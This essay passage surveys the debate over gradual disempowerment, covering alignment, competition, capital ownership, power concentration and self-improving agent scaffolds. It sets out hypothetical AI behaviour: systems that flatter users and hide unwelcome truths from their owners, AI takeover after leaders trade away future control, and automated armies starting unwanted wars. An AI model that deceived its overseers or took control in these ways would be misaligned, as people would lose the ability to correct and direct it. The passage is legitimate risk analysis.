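Kosoy argued that alignment might solve the bargaining problem too. Once companies had aligned AI systems, they could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought there was a small chance its peers would do the same. This makes sense if cooperation can be conditional, because a system that cooperates only with those that reciprocate loses little when none do. Kosoy called the idea plausible and said it needed more research.

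In the example of the two boards, each would gain 3 from an agreement to keep the check-ins. Aligned chief executives would presumably notice this and propose such an agreement, but each would still need a way to verify that the other company was complying.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, applied the idea to governments. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell leaders that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including them. A few powers could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in annual output, and China produced more than $14 trillion, so they could bear a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller states. Shulman expected them to treat AI more like nuclear weapons than climate change, because the leaders' own lives would be at stake. He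 concluded that reasonably good single-single alignment would remove most of the risk, though he allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous gambles.

Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. He didn't derive either figure, so they mostly show how far apart the two sides were. A commenter raised a more specific objection, imagining military AI systems that are honest but bad at bargaining. They make hair-trigger threats, sincerely advise their governments that this is the best strategy, and start a war that nobody wanted. Shulman answered that systems powerful enough to be given such a role should be able to forecast the danger, but this depends on their competence, which alignment doesn't guarantee.

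The weakest point in Critch's case is his argument that the parts of companies that care only about production might cooperate with one another better than whole societies do, because they have fewer values to reconcile. Christiano asked for an example and offered a counterexample. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose money to one that sold them, so competition would select against this kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But they could do that for their owners' benefit, so the example doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

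### The 2025 discussion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, raised the objection again in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He linked to Kosoy's and Christiano's comments and said he remained sceptical of the scenario if researchers solved single-single alignment at little extra cost.

His argument requires less cooperation than Kosoy's. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power. They can ask an AI system whether a proposed way of running a company or a state would make them lose control, and choose something else if it would. Some people would therefore stay in charge even if nobody made a deal. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt also doubted that the falling value of human labour would cause huge numbers of deaths, and estimated in the comments that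 feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output. He did worry about people using AI to seize power. Tom Davidson went further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that organizations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. A system aligned with a company or a ministry serves an institution that may be less aligned with people than it looks. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions as much as they direct them. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) imagined people holding 60% of the world's agency, with corporations and states holding 20% each. He thinks giving everyone a personal AI representative would help slightly but wouldn't solve the problem. If corporations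 and states get AI systems as well, nothing guarantees that people will keep their 60%.

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, flatly denied that alignment solves gradual disempowerment. He described two competing groups, each made up of people and AI systems. Group A's people ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B's people ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. Only the more powerful group survives the week. Krueger predicted that A would win, but that its people would no longer be in power.

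Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive. He also had B's people ask instead for as much expected power for themselves as possible. An aligned AI could then pursue power exactly as A's AI does, while spending a tiny fraction of resources on keeping B's people alive and letting them decide how to use resources in the long run. He supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If alignment is already solved, B has almost a 50% chance of winning. If it isn't, B might spend a month on it, with a 50% chance of success. B would then win only if it had also started more than a month ahead, which has a 2/6 chance, so its overall chance is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. Greenblatt agreed that these odds are much worse, but blamed B's failure to align its AI and A's indifference to staying in control.

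Greenblatt suspected that he and Krueger really disagreed about the alignment tax, the extra time, money or lost performance that comes with using an aligned system. Greenblatt expected a one-time tax, while Krueger expected a recurring one. Small recurring losses compound quickly. If staying in charge reduces B's power relative to A by 1% each week, its relative power falls to 59% of its starting level after a year and to about 7% after five.

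Krueger had given two reasons to expect a recurring cost. First, an AI system that follows its user's wishes might offer to build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user might accept. After seven such gambles, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 48%. Second, even a perfectly aligned system is risky to trust without strong evidence that it is aligned, and people can save money by not gathering that evidence. These are good reasons to think competition can undermine an alignment method that works, but they don't apply if alignment is both cheap and easy to verify, which is the case Greenblatt had in mind.

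Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that a bad outcome does not necessarily mean the AI system was misaligned. People often prefer not to question a cherished belief or upset their colleagues. An AI system that respects those wishes is following its user's preferences, even if the user ends up miserable or dead. A system could give more weight to what people would want on reflection, but then its developers would be deciding which preferences count, and the user would lose some control. It is also not enough for a few users to be wise. If half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty against reducing oversight, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race to reduce oversight will continue.

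### Duvenaud's crux

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author of the paper, was less certain than Krueger. He called Greenblatt's point an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and accepted that solving alignment might be enough. He has also called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". In a related discussion, he said that for him the outcome depended on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

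His first example was a local arms race in which every government has a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make irreversible threats first, and the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear of eventually losing power. More intelligence makes it easier to find an agreement and detect cheating, but also easier to hide cheating. Neither side produced evidence about which effect would be larger.

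Duvenaud's other example was a troop of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some people represent the monkeys faithfully, but other people and organizations care about their own growth and create wealth faster than those representatives can. Companies bid for the forest and governments tax it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he made a similar point about the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

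Both comparisons show that owning almost everything at the start doesn't guarantee keeping it. However, the aristocrats lost out to other people, and the monkeys lose their forest to people and organizations that were never trying to serve them. Greenblatt could reply that if every AI system served some person, whatever some people lost would go to other people. For the comparisons to support a loss by humanity as a whole, some powerful organizations would have to effectively answer to nobody, which Kulveit thinks already happens to a degree.

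Much of the disagreement depends on which of three levels of alignment a prediction assumes. An AI system at the lowest level obeys its user. A system at the next level serves its user's considered interests, meaning what the user would want with good information and time to reflect. A system at the highest level serves humanity, including people who don't own or use it. Neither side set out its predictions in this form, and the last row extends their arguments to a case they barely discussed.

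| What the AI system does | Prediction of those who place the risk in AI systems | Prediction of those who place the risk in competition |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys its user | Users who ask for honest advice can protect themselves. If the system pleases its user while working against the user's interests, the harm comes from misalignment. | Boards order their systems to skip check-ins because rival boards do, and people lose control while the systems obey. |
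| Serves its user's considered interests | Some people keep control, because their systems warn them, invest for them and negotiate where a deal would help. Most people may still lose influence. | The systems may see the trap, but each user still loses by holding back alone. The result depends on whether agreements become easier to reach and enforce. |
| Serves humanity | People keep what they need, and handing decisions to AI may even improve their lives. | People do well if nearly all powerful systems are like this. If only some are, firms and states with more ruthless systems gain ground. |

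## The case that a few people end up with the power

Greenblatt expected some people to stay in charge if AI systems are aligned, but there could be only a few dozen of them. This outcome, where a few people keep control and most lose it, is called power concentration. Tom Davidson, who has also studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration.

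Davidson knew of no version of gradual disempowerment that doesn't require misaligned AI, takes power from every human, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected that the last requirement was too strict, because a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson accepted this and qualified the claim.

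Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment can concentrate power without anyone setting out to take it illegally. Owners let competition continue, firms and governments stop needing most people, and those people lose their influence. Davidson thinks coups would concentrate power further, but counts gradual disempowerment as a separate route. Kulveit and colleagues also recognize the danger that a small group gains power, and add that people might effectively hand much of their power to AI systems. The dispute is about whether the few people who still held power would lose it too.

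### Income without wages

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But firms, machines and land will still produce capital income, such as profits and rent, and by default people own them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. If AI systems earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because firms can quickly build more chips and run more copies. If AI systems earned much more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

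Suppose AI systems earn 30% of all income and people receive the other 70% as owners. If a government taxes the AI systems' income at 50% and gives the proceeds to people, people then have 70% + 15% = 85% of all income.

The same 85% of income could be divided among people in very different ways. In a society of 100 people with equal amounts of capital, each would have 0.85% of all income. If ten of them own all the capital and the government shares the tax revenue equally, each owner has 7.15% and each of the other 90 has 0.15%, so an owner has nearly 48 times as much as a non-owner. If the government gives the tax revenue only to its supporters, some people have nothing. Davidson doesn't dispute this, and says the economic argument points strongly towards concentration.

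*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why the need for labour has limited this kind of inequality so far. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, while workers have more equipment to use and their wages rise. Once robots can do the hammering, this correction stops, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, rises towards 100%.

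Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Many poorer families' main asset is a cheap house, which would gain little value from automation. In a fully automated economy, the coefficient for income might settle at, say, 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would rise further if the rich went on saving more and earning higher returns than others.

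Trammell and Patel think only a steep global tax on capital could prevent this, unless the rich become unusually generous. It matters whether Davidson's tax is global too, because a country with no AI companies would have little AI income to tax, and its workers could no longer help it catch up with richer countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that individuals would find it much harder to regain influence through hard work.

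The 85% figure also describes only one point in time. If AI systems had no running costs and saved everything left after tax, while people saved half of their income, AI systems would contribute 15 of every 57.5 units of new investment, or about 26%. Their share of capital would grow each year. Davidson answers that AI systems can't save if they earn only enough to cover their running costs. A critic replied that competition among companies doesn't hold all of them at zero profit, and that the successful ones reinvest and build lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close.

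AI systems could save only if they owned something. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning things, since a person can compete just as well by letting an AI system make as much money as possible without oversight and keeping the profits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies run by AI systems but owned by people, notes that an owner would not be inclined to let the company's assets serve the AI system's private goals. But a founder could choose to leave a company to a trust whose AI trustees reinvest every profit for a stated purpose. No living person would receive the income, although the AI systems would be doing exactly what the founder asked.

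### Whether ownership would hold

Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, explains how owners can fall behind even if no one takes their property. Like Duvenaud, Millidge starts from the landowners of the Industrial Revolution. The best returns came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers. In principle, landowners could have bought a share of everything, but even today investors can't do that in practice. Index funds hold established companies, while new companies are often private and may grow so fast on their own profits that they need little outside money.

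Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours a more recent example in August 2025, when ordinary people could not invest directly in the AI companies Anthropic and xAI but bigger investors could. Commenters objected to this reply to Davidson because the rules that shut out ordinary people also shut out most AI systems, so they mainly favour some people over others. Another commenter pointed out that the landowners had no aligned AI. If they had held 60% of the capital, and 60% of all industrialists and workers had been fully devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept their share.

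Kulveit's objection about property rights is harder to answer. These rights depend on a state that enforces them, though Americans and Britons think of them as very stable. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does now. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

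Davidson suggested a way to make people less dependent on the state. A government could use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income without yearly redistribution. But a later government could repeal that law, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would have less reason than today's governments to fear the people it was taking from.

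Zvi's *Dos Capital* collects blunter replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, compares relying on property rights to waving a card that reads "I OWN YOU" at the sea. He has in mind a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about human law, and Davidson would agree that such a misaligned AI is dangerous. A government, however, could confiscate property without any misaligned AI. The officials who did so would end up with the property themselves, so this would be another case of power concentration.

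### The people at the top

Davidson then asks how the remaining few could lose power. The United States, China and a small number of companies lead in AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Davidson says that dozens of people control these states and companies, and that if researchers have solved alignment, truthful AI advisers can warn these people that they are about to lose everything. Governments can also regulate the companies. In the worst case, leaders could wait out a fierce competition in a bunker and later take charge of whatever their AI delegates had won.

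Davidson expects cooperation because the same leaders would face the same choice many times. In the earlier example of two boards, a board that drops its check-ins gains 2 in that round. If the rival notices and drops its own for good, the first board gets 7 instead of 10 in every later round. Breaking the agreement then benefits a board only if it values each round at less than 40% of the one before.

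Some leaders may be impatient enough to give up later control in exchange for power now. The co-author who objected to Davidson's bar imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI system takes over. The more leaders accept such deals, the harder they are to refuse, because a leader who refuses may fall behind and not survive to enjoy the future. There is also no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

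The number of people who have to agree matters too. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so power is still spread quite widely. Davidson expects coordination to become easier, partly because fewer people will hold power. But the easier it becomes for those few to save themselves, the more people will probably have lost their influence already.

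Power that most people lose also does not necessarily pass to somebody else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that control is not always zero-sum, so several parties can lose it at once. For example, if two automated armies start a war that neither government wanted, both governments have lost control and nobody has gained it.

### The king and the tax office

Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control large states and companies. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors collected customs for the crown from about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the revenue. The office still works in the king's name, but the king now has little say in what it does. The owner of an automated company could end up in a similar position, with an income on paper and little influence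 over how it is used.

Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the American state as an institution, officials may just rubber-stamp decisions, and no human holds real power. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals. He also asked why systems that serve the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. But constitutions deliberately stop individual officials from redirecting the state, so an official who saw the danger might lack the authority to act.

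A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after trying to rule against Parliament, James II was overthrown in favour of a king who accepted much less power, the American colonies broke away by force, and Louis XVI was beheaded in France. British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully only after all this. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the others then surrendering, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover.

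Bogdanor (1997), in *The Future of Constitutional Monarchy*, gives this some support for a later period. Five emperors, eight kings and eighteen more dynasties disappeared during the reign of George V, which Bogdanor attributes more to military defeat and revolution than to the spread of republican ideas. But these monarchies ended, whereas the king in Kulveit's example keeps his title. Queen Victoria is a closer match. WordDisk's *Constitutional and absolute monarchy* says that she kept a prime minister in office against the will of Parliament in 1839, but by the end of her reign could not block William Gladstone, whom she found unacceptable. She could still veto his choice of war secretary in 1886. She lost this power without being deposed, although she and her ministers knew what had happened to earlier kings.

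The same commenter also suggested a less violent cause. Commoners wrote most of the best books, and reading them sometimes persuaded aristocrats to give up power. AI systems that produce most of our culture might persuade people to do the same. But the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. By contrast, AI systems that favour human control might be just as entertaining as the rest, even with only 1% of the funding.

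The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, which is a problem for Davidson's reliance on legal ownership. But the power that kings and aristocrats lost went to other people. An institution that nobody directs is easier to imagine after automation, because an automated tax office, unlike the king's, might have no people in it.

### Ten times less likely

Davidson grants that everyone could lose power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a rough guess, made after a couple of days with the paper. If those other outcomes have a 20% chance, then everyone losing power this way has a 2% chance, which is still high for a permanent loss. Duvenaud's own forecast is partly compatible with Davidson's guess. He told Rob Wiblin that the most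 likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment and then ends in an alignment failure or a much faster takeover.

Davidson also made the best case for the opposite view. In the first version, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs use AI systems that don't seek power but do waste resources. To compete, people have to use systems that spend more than 99% of what they produce on aims that are worthless to humans. Many people come to think this is fine. Leaders could stop it only by agreeing, but no bloc will let a rival's AI inspect its systems, for fear of giving away secrets. This version involves misaligned AI, so it is compatible with Davidson's main claim.

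In the second version, researchers have solved alignment. Companies could sell truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery, and truthful AI makes the companies look bad. A company that won't admit this to itself may stop using truthful AI internally, so even its owners get no warning. The few people who still want the truth hold less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still doubted it was a large risk. AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check, and that honesty may carry over to other questions. Employees also have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. Whether this version counts as solved alignment depends on the definition, because a flattering system gives users what they ask for without serving their considered interests. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment is possible even if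 AI systems do what their developers want and approve of, and settle conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less in that case.

### Firms as instruments of their owners

If Davidson is right, firms matter mainly as tools of their owners. When ten retailers automate their refunds, competition affects which retailers grow and how much of the saving reaches customers, but any remaining profit goes to shareholders. An investor with shares in all ten doesn't need to care which one wins. Requiring a person to handle unclear refund claims would save some jobs but wouldn't change who owns the retailers. Taxing capital, spreading its ownership and stopping owners from buying political influence would address the concentration of power more directly.

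Not every concentration of ownership is a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that one would also have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* offers part of an explanation by arguing that powerful people have less reason to care about others whose labour they no longer need. Elections and courts might still restrain the powerful.

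Kulveit's tax office example complicates the proposal to give every citizen shares in automated companies, because the shares would help only if shareholders could still make those companies act differently. It therefore matters who legally controls a firm and whether those people still understand it well enough to use their authority.

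## Whether the firm or the model does the adapting

The five-premise argument assumes that firms do the adapting, by rewriting prompts and rearranging jobs around a frozen model. Researchers can test the effect of scaffolds, the software around a model, fairly easily by changing the scaffold while holding the model's weights fixed. They know much less about how firms change jobs, procedures and decision rights, which matter more for gradual disempowerment.

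### Experiments with fixed weights

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one that rewrites its own scaffold. It started as a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the procedure picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent examined logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

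The first version solved 20% of the problems in SWE-bench, a standard test of real software repairs, and the best later version solved 50%. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as editing a few lines of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The smaller gain is probably the fairer measure, because with 80 versions, some will do well on any 50 tasks by luck.

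Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group, left the program unchanged in *Agentic Context Engineering* and let the model, DeepSeek-V3.1, build up a playbook of advice to itself. After each attempt at a task, the model drew lessons and added them to the playbook as separate entries. Its average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email, rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% without being given the correct answers, when it had to judge its attempts from signs such as whether its code ran. On two tests of financial analysis, its average rose from 69.1% to 81.9%.

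In the financial tests, the model's accuracy at labelling documents also fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to learn as it went along without correct answers. A refund desk could easily be in this position, since customers rarely report that the system approved a false claim. A system with frozen weights can also forget if its notes are badly kept. An older method, which rewrote all of its notes at every step, cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model had managed with no notes.

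*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) handed more of the design work to AI. It gave a coding agent the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold, or "harness", and had the agent write better ones. The agent's best scaffold for classifying texts scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the playbook method. A scaffold it wrote for olympiad mathematics raised the average accuracy of five models by 4.7 points, although the search had used only one of them.

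Lee and colleagues' third result needs more caution because they searched for the scaffold and tested it on the same 89 long computer tasks, a set called TerminalBench-2. The new scaffold reached 76.4%, slightly above the 74.7% of the better of the two human designs the search started from. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes another automated search, cites an evaluation that found limited gains from such methods on tasks kept out of the search.

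### How much the scaffold matters compared with the model

Public results suggest that scaffolds affect performance about as much as models do, so firms can make a real difference by adapting them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The median gap between the best and worst results is 15.6 points when the same model is used with several scaffolds, and 12.0 points when the same scaffold is used with several models. These gaps partly reflect effort, because the entries came from teams with different budgets.

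A more controlled test found a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three open models that each attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The last two percentages make the differences look smaller than they are. If about half of the attempts succeeded, a model's score would typically differ from the average by about 8 points and a scaffold's by about 3. The scaffold affected success less than the model did, but it changed token use a good deal. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A firm under competitive pressure would want the cheaper scaffold even if both were equally accurate.

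At the other extreme, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. The two results are compatible, because a bad scaffold can ruin a good model's performance while three decent scaffolds may perform about equally well.

Stronger models also seem to need less help with routine work. In results collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of SWE-bench problems depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with both a minimal and an elaborate scaffold. The elaborate scaffold became less useful for repairing software as the models improved, but on more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole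 program, the stronger models were the ones that could use it.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics, where better models take over the simpler parts of a scaffold and make more ambitious scaffolds possible. Firms are therefore unlikely to run out of things to adapt, but much of what they build may not last. Step-by-step instructions that took months to perfect could become unnecessary when the next model is released.

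### What researchers know about firms

None of these experiments changed anybody's job. The best-known account of how firms change work to suit a new technology comes from research on earlier technologies. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology, such as computers, also has to invent new processes and retrain its staff. This work costs money, but official statistics mostly do not count its results as output. Measured productivity therefore understates the firm's progress at first and overstates it later, when the investment pays off, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

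Suppose a retailer takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work for a year to redesign how it handles refunds. It serves fewer customers with the same wage bill, so it looks less productive even though it is building something valuable. The J-curve supports the view that much of the benefit of AI comes from reorganization, and it could explain why some firms benefit only long after they get the model. But productivity would also start slowly and then rise if the first models were not good enough and later ones were.

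Direct evidence about AI and workplace design is thin. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers and sorted them by the aspect of design they address, such as the learning loop through which workers and AI systems both improve from working together. Most of the papers, 87, cover the psychological and social side of work. Only 14 provide direct evidence on who has the authority to decide, and only 4 cover how firms divide tasks between people and AI, although changes in decision authority and task division mattered most at the call centre. Of the 76 papers that discuss human-centred automation under the label "Industry 5.0", none measures a firm's design on several dimensions and links the result to productivity.

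Espinal Maya adds survey data from 6,799 Colombian manufacturers showing that better-managed firms tended to innovate more. The survey covers 2019 and 2020, before firms had today's AI systems. The correlation may also arise because innovative firms attract good managers.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates how organizations of people and AI agents might learn by testing different workflows and deciding which to keep. When conditions were stable, keeping all past evidence raised the net value of each task from 0.452 to 0.480. When the best and worst workflows swapped places partway through, the old evidence made the organization slower to change. A firm with years of notes about its AI system might have the same problem after a major new release.

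In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) simulated a workflow with several stages and too few human reviewers to cover them all. Reviewing a stage changed the skills of both the people and the AI systems there, so the best stage to review next kept changing. A simple rule for assigning reviewers captured nearly all the benefit of the best policy. The rule kept giving people different work without changing itself, so counting reorganizations at such a firm would miss this adaptation.

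### New models every few months

One objection to the second premise is that models are frozen only between releases. Developers release new ones every few months, often after studying how people used the last one, so on this view models do learn from their work, but through the developer. A retailer that changes nothing still gets a better system when its supplier replaces the model. The gains can be large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that with the same scaffold, the SWE-bench score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

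Outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a gain comes from customers' use, because a new model may also have had more computing power and better training data. But a recent experiment shows one way a firm's adaptations could end up in a model. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) first developed specialized scaffolds for spreadsheets, everyday applications and chemistry. A second AI agent then used the guidance in those scaffolds to correct a small model's proposed steps before they ran. The researchers trained the small model on the corrected transcripts and removed the specialized scaffolds.

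Training raised the model's average success rate from 23.3% to 44.3%. The model with its original weights had reached 41.7% with the specialized scaffolds attached, so training preserved all of that gain and added slightly to it. Training also cut the tokens needed per task by 27% to 86%, which gives developers a commercial reason to move successful adaptations into the weights. However, Ye and colleagues used public test tasks, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether developers do this with their customers' records.

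If they did, one retailer's method for judging damaged parcels could end up in a model that all its rivals rent. The retailer would still have discovered the method, so the second premise would still hold for where the adaptation started. But the retailer would no longer have the method to itself, and a developer with thousands of customers could spread it much faster than retailers could by copying one another.

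### Dividing the credit

There may be no unique answer to how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the firm, so trying to measure each share may not settle the matter. Suppose a firm produces 10 units a day and could adopt a new model, reorganize, or do both.

| | Old organization | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 11 |
| New model | 12 | 20 |

Adopting the model and reorganizing the firm together raise output from 10 units to 20. If the firm adopts the model first, output rises from 10 to 12, so the model seems to contribute 2 units and the reorganization the other 8. If the firm reorganizes first, output rises from 10 to 11, and the model then adds 9. The model therefore accounts for either a fifth or nine-tenths of the gain, depending on which change comes first.

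The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. It assigns (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 units to the model and (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 to the reorganization. This is a reasonable way to divide a bonus between two departments, but it is less satisfying as an account of causes, because 7 of the 10 units appear only when the firm makes both changes (20 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 7), and splitting those 7 equally is a convention.

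Wang describes how such a combined effect can arise. A software team can draft 4 pieces of work a day, review 5 and integrate 9, so it finishes 4. If AI doubles drafting to 8, the team finishes only 5, because work piles up at review. If the team instead raises only its review capacity, to 8, it still finishes 4. With both changes, it finishes 8, because each removes a bottleneck that would have blocked most or all of the other's benefit.

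The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment provides a real version of the table. Zhang and colleagues also ran the original and best versions of the scaffold with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the original scaffold, the older model scored 20% and the newer one 19%. With the best scaffold, they scored 50% and 59.5%. Switching to the newer model changed the score by −1 point with the original scaffold and 9.5 points with the best one, so the model's Shapley average is 4.25 points of the total gain of 39.5. This comparison favours the scaffold, since the original was deliberately basic and the models were only one step apart. Comparing a basic model with a much later one in two good scaffolds would probably favour the model.

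A combined effect also appears when researchers alternate between training a model and improving its scaffold. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small open models. For questions that required searching documents, improving the scaffold alone matched the best result from training alone, with far fewer attempts. In mathematics, improving the scaffold did almost nothing at first, but the same search for better scaffolds began to work after the model had received a little training. Alternating between the two beat either one alone by 7.7 to 24.4 points.

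Researchers can report the combined effect separately, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for medical tasks. But the paper's summary figure for the scaffold's share still includes the combined effect, which is a choice of convention.

For someone deciding where to intervene, the shares matter less than the effect of blocking one of the changes. In the invented example, a rule that stopped the reorganization would cut output from 20 to 12, a loss of 8. A rule that kept out the new model would cut it to 11, a loss of 9. The two losses add up to 17, which is more than the whole gain of 10. If the gain in output came from removing people, either rule would prevent most of it. Someone who blames firms and someone who blames models could both correctly cite this firm as a case where their preferred rule works.

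### Models that learn in use

The objection about new releases would become much stronger if models updated their weights while people used them. In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method that lets a model write its own training notes and use them to change its weights. According to a column in Mint, the method raised a small model's score on a set of puzzles from zero to over 70%. In another test, a larger model learned more from its own notes than from notes written by GPT-4.1.

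Google has pursued related research. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed treating a model as a set of smaller, nested learning problems to reduce or avoid catastrophic forgetting. A month later, *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) described models that update a core memory while they run. The most developed proposal so far is *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), which Google Research publicized in a post on 27 October 2026.

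According to Search Engine Journal, the model holds new information in short-term memory while awake and takes no input during this "sleep". It first moves selected information into long-term weights, using parts of the network that had been inactive so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then "dreams" by generating practice examples that mix knowledge from different areas, filtering them and training on the ones that pass. In one test, the model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones, while standard training made it forget them.

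These experiments used open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users. The post gives neither the compute needed for a sleep cycle nor any plans to put the method into a product. If a cycle took as much compute as a full training run, few developers would want to run one every night.

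Mint's column, also from October 2026, says that the AI laboratories have not yet released models that learn in use. The first premise therefore still seems to hold for the leading general-purpose products, despite minor exceptions such as the start-up Trajectory. The column predicts that this will change and suggests that probably only safety concerns are holding the laboratories back. That may underestimate the remaining problems of forgetting and cost.

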